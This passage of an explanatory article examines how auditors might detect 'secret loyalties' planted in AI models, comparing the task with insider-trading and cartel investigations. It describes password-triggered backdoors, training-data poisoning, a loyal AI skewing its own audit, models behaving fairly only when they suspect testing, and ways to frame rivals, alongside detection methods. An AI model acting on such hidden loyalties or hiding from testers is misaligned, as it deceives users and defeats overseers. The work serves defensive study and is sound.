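But collecting more answers can't correct a flawed comparison. If the principal's name is slightly more familiar than the control's, that alone could produce a difference of 0.05 points, and a test with 13.8 million trials would detect it just as reliably. Matching two companies closely enough to prevent this is probably impossible.

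Dividing the prompts by subject works better than testing overall averages if the loyalty activates within one of the subjects. Suppose the auditor tests 25 candidates on each of 100 subjects, for a total of 2,500 tests. After correcting for that number, each test needs about 2,440 trials to detect a 5-point preference. That makes 6.1 million trials, compared with 345 million for the overall averages. The difference to detect is also 5 points again, so small imperfections in the controls matter much less.

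Whether the tests detect the hidden beneficiary depends on how well their subjects match the loyalty's activation condition. If the loyalty activates in only half of the prompts on its subject, the average preference across that subject is 2.5 points, and each test needs about 9,800 trials. The condition might not be a subject. Lamerton and Roger's models, for example, responded to what users already believed.

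### A password leaves nothing to measure

If a loyalty activates only after a password, the model may treat every candidate fairly in every prompt that lacks the password. The abnormal gain in those prompts is then exactly zero, so no number of them will reveal the loyalty. Guessing the password is also impractical, since eight random letters and digits can form about 218 trillion passwords.

Kwon calls the situation "less favourable" when a password triggers a model's loyalty than when the model acts on it using its own judgement. Looking inside the model before deployment may not help, because any reasoning about the principal might also appear only after the password is given.

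Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026) describes how such a loyalty might spread. An insider puts the password into a company's code or a model's standing instructions, and each copy of the model that reads it passes it on to other copies. The password would then appear in the company's logs, so monitoring after deployment could detect the loyalty even if tests before release had missed it. But someone would have to recognise the password among a great deal of ordinary text, and the loyalty would already be active.

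Forethought also suggests trying to remove the loyalty without finding the password. A developer could train the model to respond to several other passwords, then train it to ignore them, and hope that it also stopped responding to the unknown one. This is a proposed experiment, and its success would depend on the model treating all the passwords alike.

### The auditor might be the beneficiary

The people who draw up a list may have a reason to leave themselves off it. For example, Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman argue in an article for the Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a think tank, that US federal agencies have little incentive to look for loyalty to the executive branch in AI systems.

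The executive branch could also influence the companies it evaluates. In 2025, the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with four leading AI companies. The Commerce Department controls export licences for the chips they need, and other agencies can bring antitrust cases against them. Officials might not have to ask for favourable treatment, because a company could guess what they wanted and provide it to win contracts.

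FAI's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* adds that evaluation is "dual-use", because the access that lets officials check a model for loyalties also lets them shape its behaviour. For example, a developer might change its model after learning which answers the government's evaluators preferred.

This argument shows a conflict of interest, but not that any administration has planted a loyalty. FAI proposes giving the work to the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or to a similarly independent new body. Dillingham and colleagues also suggest reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which used to advise Congress. However, an evaluator funded by Congress might hesitate to test for loyalty to congressional leaders, so several evaluators with different interests would be safer.

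Independent researchers could start testing without new legislation, because congressional offices mostly use the same commercial products as the public. Their tests would miss a loyalty that activated only in a government version or in response to classified material.

A developer that audits its own model has a similar conflict, and an AI system that helps with the audit might too. A loyal AI could leave its principal off the list or judge the principal's results leniently. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety classifier, a model that screens text for harmful content. The paper recommends that governments get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems they evaluate.

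### Letting the data suggest candidates

An auditor could start without a list of beneficiaries by collecting a model's answers, having a second model name everyone who might gain from each one, and counting the names. The auditor would then compare the counts with those for reference models, pick the most suspicious names, and test them on new prompts.

The new prompts matter because a large enough set of names will always contain some with surprising counts by chance. Suppose the second model finds 2,000 names, none of which the target favours, and the auditor picks the 25 with the most surprising counts. A threshold corrected for 25 tests allows an error rate of 0.2% per test. If the auditor applied it to the same answers, about four names would pass, because the 25 were selected from 2,000 comparisons (2,000 × 0.002 = 4). On new answers, the chance of one or more passing would be at most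 5%.

The full procedure is still a proposal, but researchers have tested parts of it. The *Bias Association Discovery Framework for Open-Ended LLM Generations* (2025) extracts descriptions of people from a model's free-form writing, merges similar ones, and keeps those statistically associated with a demographic group. It then removes associations that are true by definition. An auditor would need a similar step, because answers to questions about a company's products will often name that company. The framework starts with a list of demographic groups but finds the descriptions without one.

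Arcuschin and colleagues came closer in their study of hiring, loan and university admission decisions. They showed a model 30 applications and had it suggest features that might affect the decision. They then tested each suggestion on 766 to 2,500 applications, adding or removing the feature and correcting for the number of suggestions. They saved about a third of the work by dropping unpromising suggestions early and stopping once the evidence was strong enough.

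To test the method, researchers gave a model 40 secret biases, each time instructing it to favour or penalise a particular feature without mentioning it in its reasoning. The method found 34 of the biases (85%) and got the direction of all 34 right. It missed the other six because a filter meant to remove biases the model explained openly mistook ordinary financial reasoning for such an explanation. An auditor interested in who benefits could leave out the filter, although more of the resulting flags would then have legitimate explanations.

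The result is encouraging, but a planted loyalty could be much harder to find. The researchers put the biases in the model's instructions instead of training them into it, and the biases applied to every application. The method also can't test a feature that nobody suggests. The model making the suggestions saw only the applications, so it would have been unlikely to propose a mining investor whom none of them mentioned.

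Collecting names from the answers would help find principals missing from the list. It might also help find groups, if the second model can suggest "domestic manufacturers" as well as individual companies. It wouldn't help much when the preference rarely activates. In 10,000 answers, a 5-percentage-point preference that activates 1% of the time adds about five recommendations, too few to put the principal among the most suspicious names.

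### Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

Auditors who can inspect a model's internals may be able to identify a possible beneficiary without seeing it gain anything. Developers often *fine-tune* an existing *base model*, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. If fine-tuning planted the loyalty, comparing the base model with the fine-tuned one might reveal whom the loyalty favors.

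In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran 10,000 ordinary texts through each model before and after finetuning and recorded its *activations*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They averaged the difference between the two versions at each of the first five tokens (words or parts of words) and translated each average into related words. For a model trained to express love for cats, these included "cat" and "kitty", even though the texts had nothing to do with cats.

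An AI investigator that received these results and could ask five questions identified the broad subject of the training for 30 of 33 models (91%). Without the results, it identified the subject for only 39%, even with 50 questions. But the method worked partly because the training was narrow. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of unrelated text, the investigator usually failed. The kind of broad training that turns a base model into a chatbot left little or no trace. A developer's normal training might therefore hide a loyalty unintentionally.

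*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) had more success with mixed training data. Its method compares the scores the two versions give to possible next tokens. At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 texts, it finds the 100 tokens whose scores have risen most, then counts how often each token appears among them. It needs those scores but not the activations.

Researchers tested the method on a model that another team had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about which answers AI scoring systems prefer, and then trained to hide them. One belief was that recipes score better if they contain chocolate. The most frequently boosted tokens included "chocolate" and pointed to at least a third of the 52 beliefs. The researchers could match tokens to beliefs because they knew what to look for. An auditor who saw only "Tech" would be unlikely to connect it to a belief about urging users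 to follow technological progress. The name of a company or politician would be a much clearer lead.

The choice of texts also affected what Kocher and colleagues found. Words for colours appeared when they used Spanish or multilingual texts, because one of the beliefs concerned colour words in Spanish answers. Detecting a loyalty that activates only on one subject might similarly require texts about that subject.

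Petrowitsch and colleagues compared several of these methods on five backdoors, including the hostility to Musk. The best method subtracted the base model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from the fine-tuned model's, then translated the main changes into words. In 11 of 12 tests, the first ten words included one associated with the backdoor. This method doesn't depend on anyone gaining, so it could find the subject of a destructive attack. Name swaps could then show whether the model favoured or harmed that subject.

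The ranking makes the task look easier than it is, because the researchers had chosen in advance which word to look for. They also found that a method for identifying triggers ranked the trigger just as high in a control model trained on the same prompts with normal answers. A prominent word may reflect only what the training data was about. An auditor needs similar controls before treating the word as a sign of a hidden behaviour.

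Some newer methods address rare activation more directly. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) trains a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary text. The reference learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the hidden one, so the two models differ most on prompts that trigger the hidden behaviour. They also differ on prompts with similar meanings, which could help an auditor find the right 1% of prompts without testing millions at random. A random password is especially hard to find by chance, but it may have no prompts close to it in meaning, so the auditor might not have this clue.

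*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a possible way to find passwords. Its method compares the suspect model's weights with those of a trusted reference and a set of clean fine-tuned models, without running the suspect. It often ranked part of the trigger first among all tokens in the model's vocabulary (49,152 in most experiments). The auditor would still have to reconstruct the rest of the password and then find out whom the model served.

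Outsiders can rarely make these comparisons for commercial models, because developers don't usually release both versions. The comparisons also work only if the base model is clean. Banerjee and Aarne cite research in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a simple backdoor during the initial training of models with up to 13 billion parameters. If an attacker planted a loyalty at that stage, both versions could have it, and subtracting one from the other would remove the evidence.

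## When does an unusual gain point to someone innocent?

A party can make an unusual gain through luck, merit, or something another person did without its knowledge. Researchers who audit AI systems have seldom had the records to tell these causes apart. Financial regulators often have such records, and they have investigated claims that traders profited from advance knowledge of two terrorist attacks.

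### Airline options before 11 September 2001

A put option is the right to sell a share at a fixed price, so it gains value when the share price falls. *Unusual Option Market Activity and the Terrorist Attacks of September 11, 2001* (Poteshman, 2006) reports that on 6 September 2001, investors traded about 25 puts on United Airlines' parent company for every call. On 10 September, the ratio for American Airlines' parent was about six. The next day, terrorists hijacked planes belonging to both airlines. When the stock market reopened, United's shares fell 43% and American's fell 40%. Several well-known academics suspected that somebody had traded on advance knowledge.

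The SEC began an investigation on 12 September and eventually examined more than 9.5 million transactions. Staff of the 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, describe some of the most suspicious trades in the *Terrorist Financing Staff Monograph*:

| Trade | Why it looked suspicious | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| United puts, 6 September | More than 20 puts for every call | One US investment adviser bought 95% of them because it expected airline shares to fall. It also bought 115,000 American shares on 10 September |
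| United puts, 7 September | One fund bought over a third of the day's puts | The fund also owned 29,000 United shares, and its position lost $85,000 when the market reopened |
| American puts, 10 September | Six puts for every call | A newsletter had recommended them the day before, and 26 of the 28 buyers interviewed gave it as their reason |
| Puts on the insurer AIG | A large purchase shortly before the attacks | A fund manager was protecting a holding of 4.2 million AIG shares and lost money overall |
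| Offshore bet against a US market index | A profit of $5 million | A wealthy European often made such bets and had lost $8 million on them in the previous six months |

The 9/11 Commission concluded that every unusual trade had an innocent explanation. In several cases, the suspicion had come from counting only part of a trader's position. The AIG investor's puts made a large profit, but the investor's shares lost more. An auditor of an AI system could make the same mistake by counting how often an assistant recommends a supplier but not how often it warns customers against that supplier.

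A high ratio of puts to calls was also less remarkable than it seemed. On 7 November 2001, the ratio for American Airlines was 7.74, and three trading days later one of its planes crashed in New York. The reasoning applied to the September trades would have suggested terrorism, which investigators all but ruled out.

Poteshman compared the September trading with more than a decade of data on options for 1,000 large companies. One measure properly separates bets on a falling price from bets on a rising one. Its highest daily value in a four-day period was at the 49th percentile, which is ordinary. But a measure of abnormal put buying was at the 96th percentile. Poteshman concluded that this was consistent with informed trading.

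That is true, but the evidence is weak. Put buying that heavy should occur in about 4% of four-day periods, or two or three times a year for a typical large company. The figure is also the higher of the two airlines' values. If their options traded independently, the chance that at least one would reach that level is about 8%. The statistics correctly showed that people had bought a lot of puts, but investigators needed the buyers' names and other holdings to find out why.

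### Short selling before 7 October 2023

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, hoping to buy them back more cheaply. In *Trading on Terror?*, Jackson and Mitts (2023) argued that some short sellers had anticipated Hamas's attack on Israel. (Mitts later helped design the screen of Polymarket bets.) On 2 October, five days before the attack, short selling made up nearly all the off-exchange trading reported in a US-listed fund of Israeli shares. By that measure, the day ranked 15th out of 3,570 trading days since 2009.

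Jackson and Mitts call this extremely unlikely to have happened by chance. But a day that extreme came about once a year, so the chance of one in any given five trading days is about 2%. That justifies an investigation but falls well short of proof.

They found a similar peak on 3 April 2023, when short sales reached 94% of the reported volume, compared with an average of 39% since the start of March. Hamas had reportedly been planning an attack around then too, so they took this as further evidence. However, 3 April and 2 October were both the first trading day of a quarter, when many funds adjust their holdings. According to Axios' *Criticism mounts of professors' controversial Hamas short-selling claims* (2023), a finance newsletter found that short sales also exceeded 90% on 2 October in funds for Canada, Brazil, Norway, the UK, Denmark and Egypt. Those funds are useful matched controls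 because nobody expected an attack on those countries, and they suggest that much of the peak had nothing to do with Israel.

Jackson and Mitts also mistakenly estimated at first that short sellers of Bank Leumi, an Israeli bank, had gained 3.2 billion shekels. The Tel Aviv Stock Exchange quotes prices in agorot, which are hundredths of a shekel, so the true figure was about 32 million. Institutional Investor's *Josh Mitts Tries to Prove Short Sellers Profited From War* reports that they corrected the error but stood by the rest of their findings.

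Israel's securities regulator looked for suspicious trading as soon as the war began and again after receiving the study, and found none either time. It said that short positions on the Tel Aviv exchange had fallen on average before the attack (Globes' *ISA: No suspicious short selling before Hamas attack*). An official at the exchange said that the Bank Leumi position belonged to an Israeli bank with strict compliance checks (L'Orient Today's *Tel Aviv bourse says no unusual trading ahead of Oct 7*). This makes it unlikely that Hamas was behind the position, but it doesn't rule out other traders who might have known about the attack.

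Mitts replied that the regulator had not examined the US-listed fund or the options traded in New York. The regulator agreed that its findings covered only trading in Israel. Jackson and Mitts acknowledge that they could not link any trade to a particular person, and note that US regulators have private data that might help. Their claim about the US trades therefore remains unsettled, but the other countries' funds make it much less convincing.

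### Innocent reasons for a model's favouritism

An AI system may favour a product because the product is better. If so, the system should stop choosing it when it becomes worse. Chu and Hou tested this by giving an invented skincare brand better specifications than a real one. The models chose the real brand only 1.7% to 4.6% of the time, depending on the product type. If a model kept choosing one supplier despite its higher price and worse service, but didn't do the same for similar suppliers, quality could not explain the preference.

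The auditor would have to try several sizes of disadvantage, because some models abandon a familiar brand more readily than others. When Chu and Hou gave the invented brand a small rating advantage, GPT chose it 92% of the time and Gemini 83%, but Claude only 22%. An auditor who tested only that level might conclude that Claude was loyal to the company that makes the familiar moisturiser. Results also vary by product, so a matched control should come from the same product category. With a similar advantage, an invented brand beat Duracell batteries 67% of the time but Anker cables only 43%.

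The favoured party may also be more common in the training data. If so, its advantage should shrink when the auditor compares it with equally well-known rivals. However, *Evaluating Brand Retrieval and Ranking in Large Language Model Recommendations* (2026) found very limited evidence of a bias towards popular brands, and six models often left out large, established ones entirely.

Models can share a preference for less famous brands. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) asked 102 models to name a brand in each of 42 categories, then to recommend one and say which they would pick. The most common answer changed in 26 categories. The models most often named Nike as a running-shoe brand but picked Brooks, and named Google as a search engine but picked DuckDuckGo.

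To find out where these preferences came from, Parikh examined three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. The base models already associated the recommended brands with advice. The largest change usually came during *preference training*, in which a model learns which of two answers is better. The probability of picking the recommended brand over the famous one then rose by 11 to 24 percentage points. Yet the training data contained almost no examples of such choices. In one model family's 260,000 pairs of answers, the better answer named the recommended brand only three times.

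A brand preference could therefore be an ordinary side effect of training even if an auditor searches the training data for the brand's name and finds almost nothing. Parikh suspects that the cause is the AI models that judge which answers are better. For one of the three models, preference training moved its choices about 8 percentage points towards brands recommended by GPT-4o, which had judged its training answers. This estimate is uncertain (the 90% interval is 2 to 14 points), and Parikh had to use a newer version of GPT-4o than the original judge. If the explanation is right, a model could acquire a preference from another company's model without anyone at either company intending it.

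Reference models are a good check, because a preference for Brooks that appears in every major developer's models is unlikely to be one person's work. Saved copies of the suspect model from each training stage would also help by showing when the preference appeared.

The model may also have absorbed its developer's perspective. Parikh found that when asked to recommend an AI assistant, Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, while other developers' models named it in 15%. But Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other companies' models did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google in the test by Betley and colleagues that tagged an AI company in a tweet.

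*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) suggests that we could test this explanation by telling the model that another company made it. In that study, models' preferences between AI companies reversed when researchers gave them a false identity. Models told that they were Kingo, an invented system, even came to prefer its developer, Ramp AI, which was also invented. They could not have learned that preference in training, so it must have come from the identity they were given.

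If a suspect model keeps favouring the same company whatever identity it is given, its sense of who made it probably isn't the cause. If the favouritism moves, that doesn't clear the developer, who might have trained the model to favour whichever company it identifies as its maker. Favouritism can also have other innocent causes. Finke and Casper point out that a company might train a model on its employees' writing, which may be unusually positive about the company. Repeating the last stages of training without that writing would show whether it mattered. They also suggest that published guidance could cause favouritism. Under Claude's constitution, for example, Claude should avoid causing reputational harm to Anthropic, although it should not privilege Anthropic's interests when helping users.

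### How accidental loyalties could hide deliberate ones

A model might become loyal to its developer's chief executive without anyone planning it. It can identify the company that made it, its training data contains many stories about loyalty to one's creator, and pleasing the chief executive might happen to earn good scores in training. If such accidental loyalties were common, someone who had planted one deliberately could claim that it was accidental too. Developers therefore have a reason to find and remove accidental loyalties even if they consider them harmless.

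Accidental loyalties are probably less dangerous, because nobody is waiting to exploit them. An executive who learned of one might report it and have it removed. But the executive might use it instead, so auditors need to test the finished model even if tampering has been prevented.

The identity of the favoured party can help an auditor tell planted loyalty from accidental favouritism. Suppose one model in 1,000 has a planted loyalty to a famous chief executive and one in 20 favours that person by accident. If an auditor finds such favouritism, the chance that somebody planted it is only about 2%. Now suppose the favoured party is an engineer whom the training data hardly mentions. If one model in 1,000 has a planted loyalty to this engineer but only one in 100,000 favours the engineer by accident, the chance that somebody planted the favouritism is about 99%.

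These rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The 99% figure also depends on the auditor already having a reason to suspect this engineer. If the auditor searched through 2,000 engineers, and one model in 1,000 had a planted loyalty to any of them, accidental cases would outnumber planted ones by 20 to 1. A model's favouring of an obscure party is therefore most incriminating when the auditor already suspected that party.

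Parikh's results show that a brand can be much less famous than its rivals and still be the usual choice of AI models, so the auditor should check whether other models favour the party too. The auditor should also look for signs of concealment. If a model favours the engineer only when nobody seems to be testing it, the favouritism is harder to explain as an accident, although a rival might have planted it to frame the engineer.

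### What to do after a flag

An auditor should start with the checks that take the least work. Suppose the audit flags the cloud supplier that received 12% of recommendations instead of 10%. The auditor would first repeat the test with prompts that weren't used to flag the supplier, varying the projects, budgets and wording. If the excess came from luck or from something peculiar to the original questions, it should mostly disappear.

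If the gain persists, the auditor would run the same test on several matched controls. If they all receive 12% too, the model probably favours a type of company, much as short selling was high in many countries' funds on 2 October.

Searching for a cause is worthwhile only then, and it usually requires the developer's cooperation. The auditor could compare copies of the model from different stages of training to narrow down when the preference appeared, then examine the data added at that stage, who supplied it, and which models judged the answers. If the preference appeared only after release, it would be better to examine the standing instructions and their editing history. Access records would show who could have changed any of these.

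Somebody who plants a loyalty in an AI system has to change something the developer controls, and this often leaves traces. An accidental preference leaves no such traces because nobody planted it. But a lack of traces doesn't prove that a preference is accidental, because a senior insider might be able to delete the records.

People may also offer innocent explanations that the auditor can check. For example, an engineer might say that conversations from a model organism project had leaked into the training data. The auditor could find out whether the project existed, when it ran and whether its conversations match those in the data.

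### The 2025 auditing game

Anthropic has tested whether investigators can trace odd behaviour to its cause. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used documents to teach a model 52 supposed biases of *reward models*, the AI systems that score answers during training. They then trained it to exploit most of these biases. The model came to do whatever it thought a reward model would like, including things it had never practised. Kocher and colleagues later tested their comparison method on a model with the same 52 beliefs.

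One model's belief about chocolate in recipes led it to favor chocolate as an ingredient. An auditor who counted ingredients would have found an abnormal gain for chocolate makers. The gain was real and resulted from deliberate training, but the chocolate makers had nothing to do with it. Swapping ingredients or repeating the test on new recipes would only have confirmed the preference.

Four teams that didn't know how Anthropic had trained the model tried to work out what was hidden in it. The three with access to its weights and training data succeeded, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

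Teams that talked with the model could notice strange answers and try to provoke more. Teams with the training data could search it for the subjects of those answers, and it contained the documents that described the biases. Teams with access to the weights could use *sparse autoencoders*, which break a model's internal activity into features that people can often interpret. A feature that is active during a strange answer may also be active when the model processes text about reward models, which suggests a connection that isn't visible in the answer itself.

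The game can't show how much each kind of access contributed, because the three successful teams had both the weights and the data, and the teams may have differed in skill. The game was also easier than a real audit in one respect, since the teams knew there was probably something to find.

Auditors can sometimes learn more from conversation alone than the fourth team did. In follow-up tests, researchers who already knew the answer found that the model described the biases when it wrote the user's side of a conversation. An outside auditor could try this if the provider's interface allowed it.

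The training documents explained why the model liked chocolate, and everyone in the game knew that Anthropic's researchers had put them there. In a real case, the auditor would still have to find out who added the documents and why. That would take access records, and probably interviews like the ones the SEC held with people who had bought airline options.

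## How could attackers evade the analysis, and what would that cost them?

People who cheat in markets learn how investigators look for them and change their methods, usually at some cost to themselves. Whoever plants a loyalty in an AI model could do the same.

### Trading in a related company

An executive who knows a takeover is coming can buy shares in a competitor or supplier that the news will also affect, instead of shares in the target. Economists call this *shadow trading*. In *Shadow Trading* (2020), Mehta, Reeb and Zhao looked for it just before companies announced earnings, mergers and new products. They found more signs of informed trading in the shares of competitors and business partners, especially when the news was big. The signs were patterns in short selling, options trading, and buy and sell orders, which don't show who was trading.

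Skilled investors who worked out the news for themselves could leave the same signs. To separate the two explanations, Mehta and colleagues looked at the three months after high-profile SEC cases against ordinary insider trading. Those cases gave insiders a reason to avoid their own company's shares but shouldn't have affected honest research. Informed trading in related companies rose by 5.1% to 36.1%, while conventional insider trading fell. Enforcement therefore seems to have moved some of the trading to related companies instead of stopping it. Mehta and colleagues estimate the profit from one episode at $139,400 to $678,000.

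An insider can also disguise a trade by buying an exchange-traded fund that holds the target's shares. In *Using ETFs to Conceal Insider Trading*, Eglīte, Štaermans and colleagues found significant levels of such trading in 3–6% of same-industry funds before mergers, worth at least $212 million a year. They also report that insiders prefer heavily traded funds, where their purchases are less likely to move the price. But if the target's shares make up 5% of a fund and jump 25%, the fund rises only about 1.25%, so the insider needs 20 times as much money to make the same profit.

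Enriques, Lee and Romano (2025) argue in *The Placebo Effect of Insider Dealing Regulation* that shadow trading affects markets in the same way as conventional insider trading, but that authorities in Europe, the UK and the United States aggressively pursue only the conventional kind.

The main American test case is *SEC v. Panuwat*. Matthew Panuwat was an executive at the drug company Medivation. Patterson Belknap's *SEC Wins Shadow Trading Trial But Court Will Get a Second Look* describes evidence that he traded in another drug company, Incyte, seven minutes after an email confirmed that Medivation would be acquired. A jury found him liable in April 2024. According to the law firm Freshfields, the judge imposed a penalty of $321,197.40, three times the trading profit.

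Medivation's policy banned employees from using its secrets to trade in "another publicly traded company", and then listed kinds of company, including competitors and partners. Panuwat argues on appeal that the policy covered only the kinds listed and that Incyte was not one of them. The trial judge treated the list as examples. Akin Gump's *Both Sides Receive Skepticism from Ninth Circuit in SEC v. Panuwat* (2026) reports that the appeal judges challenged both sides at the hearing on 11 June 2026 and had not ruled by 17 June. If the court upholds the verdict, it will be the first federal appeals court to recognise shadow trading as insider trading, according to The Regulatory Review's *Ninth Circuit to Consider “Shadow” Theory of Insider Trading*.

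In the same way, a loyal AI model could favour a company whose success would help its principal, without ever favouring the principal directly.

### Using someone else's name

A *nominee* holds an account or a company on behalf of somebody who wants to stay hidden. Fei Yan's brokerage account in a different name was a simple example. In an AI audit, the favoured company could likewise belong on paper to someone with no visible connection to the principal.

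Registers of *beneficial owners*, the people who really own or control a company, are supposed to reveal such arrangements, but access and coverage vary. The UK has had a public register since 2016. The EU's Court of Justice struck down general public access to member states' registers in November 2022, and a 2024 directive gives access to people with a legitimate interest, such as journalists. In March 2025, the US Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting their owners to its register. Even a complete register can contain false declarations. Registers also typically cover only people who hold at least about a quarter of a company or otherwise control it, so a principal with a 10% stake might not appear.

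Nominees might keep the money or talk to investigators, and the principal may leave a record when collecting the gains. An auditor who can't find a link between a favoured company and the model's developer should therefore look at where the company's profits go, though this usually takes legal powers that auditors don't have.

### Sharing the gains

Members of a bid-rigging ring can take turns winning so that each member's share of the contracts looks normal. Click-spammers have tried something similar by registering one publisher as several, so that each appears to earn less per user. According to Dave and colleagues, an ad network can easily recombine these publishers if they share a bank account, and opening separate accounts is costly and risky. A loyal AI model could likewise spread its favours among several allies of its principal, so that none gains enough to stand out.

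The principal would then keep only what the allies passed back. Each extra ally would also know about the scheme and could report it. Ortner, Chassang and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Screening Adaptive Cartels* that statistical evidence against a ring may help persuade members to confess in return for leniency. An auditor's flag could therefore be useful even if it proved nothing against any particular ally.

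### Behaving well for testers

Honey, a browser extension owned by PayPal, offers shoppers discount codes. It also earns *affiliate commissions*, which online shops pay to whoever supplied the last link a customer clicked before buying. Because Honey runs in the shopper's browser, it can present its own link just before the purchase and take a commission that another website had earned. Many affiliate networks therefore require such software to "stand down", or not show its link, when another website has already referred the customer.

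Edelman alleges in *Honey's Dieselgate* that Honey obeyed this rule only when the user looked like a tester. Its software stood down if the user had an account less than 30 days old, had earned too few reward points, was on a blacklist, or had browser cookies from the websites where affiliates manage their commissions.

Edelman tested this by changing one thing at a time. With few points, Honey stood down. When Edelman made the software register tens of thousands of points, it showed its link. When Edelman then logged in to an affiliate network's website, it stood down again. Honey's code, settings files and reports to its own servers all matched these results. As chief scientist at a firm that monitors affiliates, Edelman has a commercial interest in the subject, but published the code and videos of the tests for others to check. The check for affiliate network cookies is the most damaging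 evidence, because an honest shopping tool has no obvious reason to check whether a user works in affiliate marketing.

Honey replied that the code "has been identified and no longer has an impact", that it predated PayPal's acquisition, and that it appeared to affect less than 0.1% of traffic. Edelman, in *In Reply to Honey’s Response*, objects that the settings kept changing after the acquisition closed in January 2020. An archived copy from April 2023 had no points requirement for most shops, but by October 2025 the standard requirement was 65,000 points, worth $650, so the change came more than three years after PayPal took over. It's unclear whether the 0.1% refers to people the software treated as testers or to occasions when it broke the rule.

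In November 2025, a judge dismissed influencers' lawsuit against PayPal because they had not shown that their contracts entitled them to the commissions, according to Bloomberg Government's *PayPal’s Honey Sheds Influencers’ Affiliate Link Hijacking Suit* (2025). That ground for dismissal doesn't settle whether Honey hid from testers.

If Edelman is right, hiding cost Honey the disputed commissions from everyone who resembled a tester. Few ordinary shoppers can have reached the 2025 threshold of $650 in points, so even with lower thresholds at some shops, those settings must have cost Honey much more than the earlier ones. The code also made Honey always stand down on eBay. Edelman attributes this to eBay's reputation for catching cheats, after its two largest affiliates faced civil and criminal cases in 2008.

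An AI model that suspected it was being tested could likewise treat everyone fairly until the test seemed to be over. Passing one test would also be weak evidence of later behaviour if the developer could change the model's instructions. PPC Land's *Honey co-founder Ryan Hudson defends extension amid fraud detection allegations* reports that Honey's rules were stored on a server and refreshed every hour, so developers could change them for 14 million Chrome users without updating the extension.

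### Making a rival look guilty

Ortner and colleagues describe how a ring could make another firm fail a regulator's test. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't report a case of a ring doing this.

One proposed test assumes that competing firms respond similarly to their circumstances. If one firm bids more for distant jobs, its rivals should too. Two ring members could make a third firm fail this test if one bid more for distant jobs and the other bid less. The third firm couldn't match both, whatever it did. But the two members wouldn't match each other either, so they would also expose themselves to investigation.

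A ring could frame a firm less conspicuously if the regulator looks for bid rotation. The ring's members would bid low when the firm had plenty of work and let the firm win when it had little. The firm would then seem to be taking turns, but the ring would have to give up some profit.

With AI, somebody could make a model favour a competitor so that an audit would cast suspicion on the competitor.

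### How a careless screen can help a cartel

A ring that can frame a firm can also discipline its own members with the threat of an investigation. Ortner and colleagues show that a badly designed screen can therefore create a cartel that would not survive without it.

Suppose two firms have no costs and the buyer will pay up to £100,000 for each contract. If both bid £100,000, each wins half the time and earns £50,000 on average. A firm that undercuts slightly wins almost £100,000 at once, but its rival then cuts its own price and neither earns anything afterwards. If each firm values income from the next contract at only 40% of income from the present one, continuing to collude is worth

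£50,000 / (1 − 0.4) = about £83,000

Undercutting is worth more, so the cartel collapses.

Cartels often form or break up suddenly, so suppose a regulator now plans to investigate and fine both firms if the winning price ever changes suddenly. A firm that undercuts will start a price war, which will trigger the fine. If the fine is worth £20,000 in today's money, undercutting brings in only £80,000. Colluding is now the better choice as long as many contracts remain before the test.

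The last contract before the test needs special treatment because a firm could undercut slightly without creating a sudden change. In the model, both firms lower their bids on that contract by exactly as much as the regulator tolerates, so any further cut would trigger the test. The regulator sees steady prices and finds nothing wrong.

### Tests that honest firms pass

The remedy is what Ortner and colleagues call an *asymptotically safe* test, one that a competitive firm passes almost surely once there is enough data. In symbols,

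probability that a competitive firm passes ≥ 1 − G(M)

where M is the number of auctions tested and G(M) shrinks to zero as M grows. A competitive firm is one that makes its most profitable bid in each auction, given how the others bid, without regard to later auctions. The condition has to hold in every market the regulator considers realistic, even if all the firm's rivals are colluding.

That last requirement prevents the test from helping a cartel. A member who leaves the ring and bids competitively throughout the period the regulator examines will almost certainly pass, so the others can't threaten that member with the fine. Honest firms are also unlikely to fail. For example, the comparison of near ties that exposed the Ohio dairies is a safe test.

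Another safe test looks for too many narrow losses. Preparing a bid costs money, so an honest firm bids only if it expects its profit to cover that cost. If it often lost by a tiny amount, it could bid slightly less, win far more contracts and still make a profit. The share of auctions that it loses by less than Δ should therefore be at most

Δ / κ

where κ is the cost of preparing a bid and both are fractions of the highest price the buyer will pay. With κ = 3% and Δ = 0.3%, that is 10%. (Ortner and colleagues cite an estimate of 2.2–3.9% of the projected cost for Californian highway contracts.)

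If the regulator flags firms that lose narrowly in more than a fraction ρ of auctions, the chance of wrongly flagging an honest firm is at most

exp(−(ρ − Δ/κ)² × M / 2)

With ρ = 30%, this limit is about 14% after 100 auctions but only about 1 in 3,000 after 400.

A cartel that knows about the test will try to pass it, so a lack of flags doesn't show that a market is competitive. The test can still break up some cartels. In a simple two-firm version of the model, the most profitable cartel has both firms bid the maximum every time, which fails the test. To pass, the firms sometimes have to accept a lower price. If they were only just patient enough to collude before, the smaller profit no longer keeps them from undercutting each other.

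Safe tests would be harder to design for AI. An honest developer's model may fail a name-swap test because it favours a familiar brand, so this test isn't safe in Ortner and colleagues' sense. They note that a regulator can combine an unsafe test with a safe one and act only against firms that fail both. An AI auditor might similarly act on a name-swap result only if records also showed that someone had secretly changed the training data. Even this would not be completely safe for an honest developer, since a hostile employee could have made the change.

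### Evidence that cartels adapt

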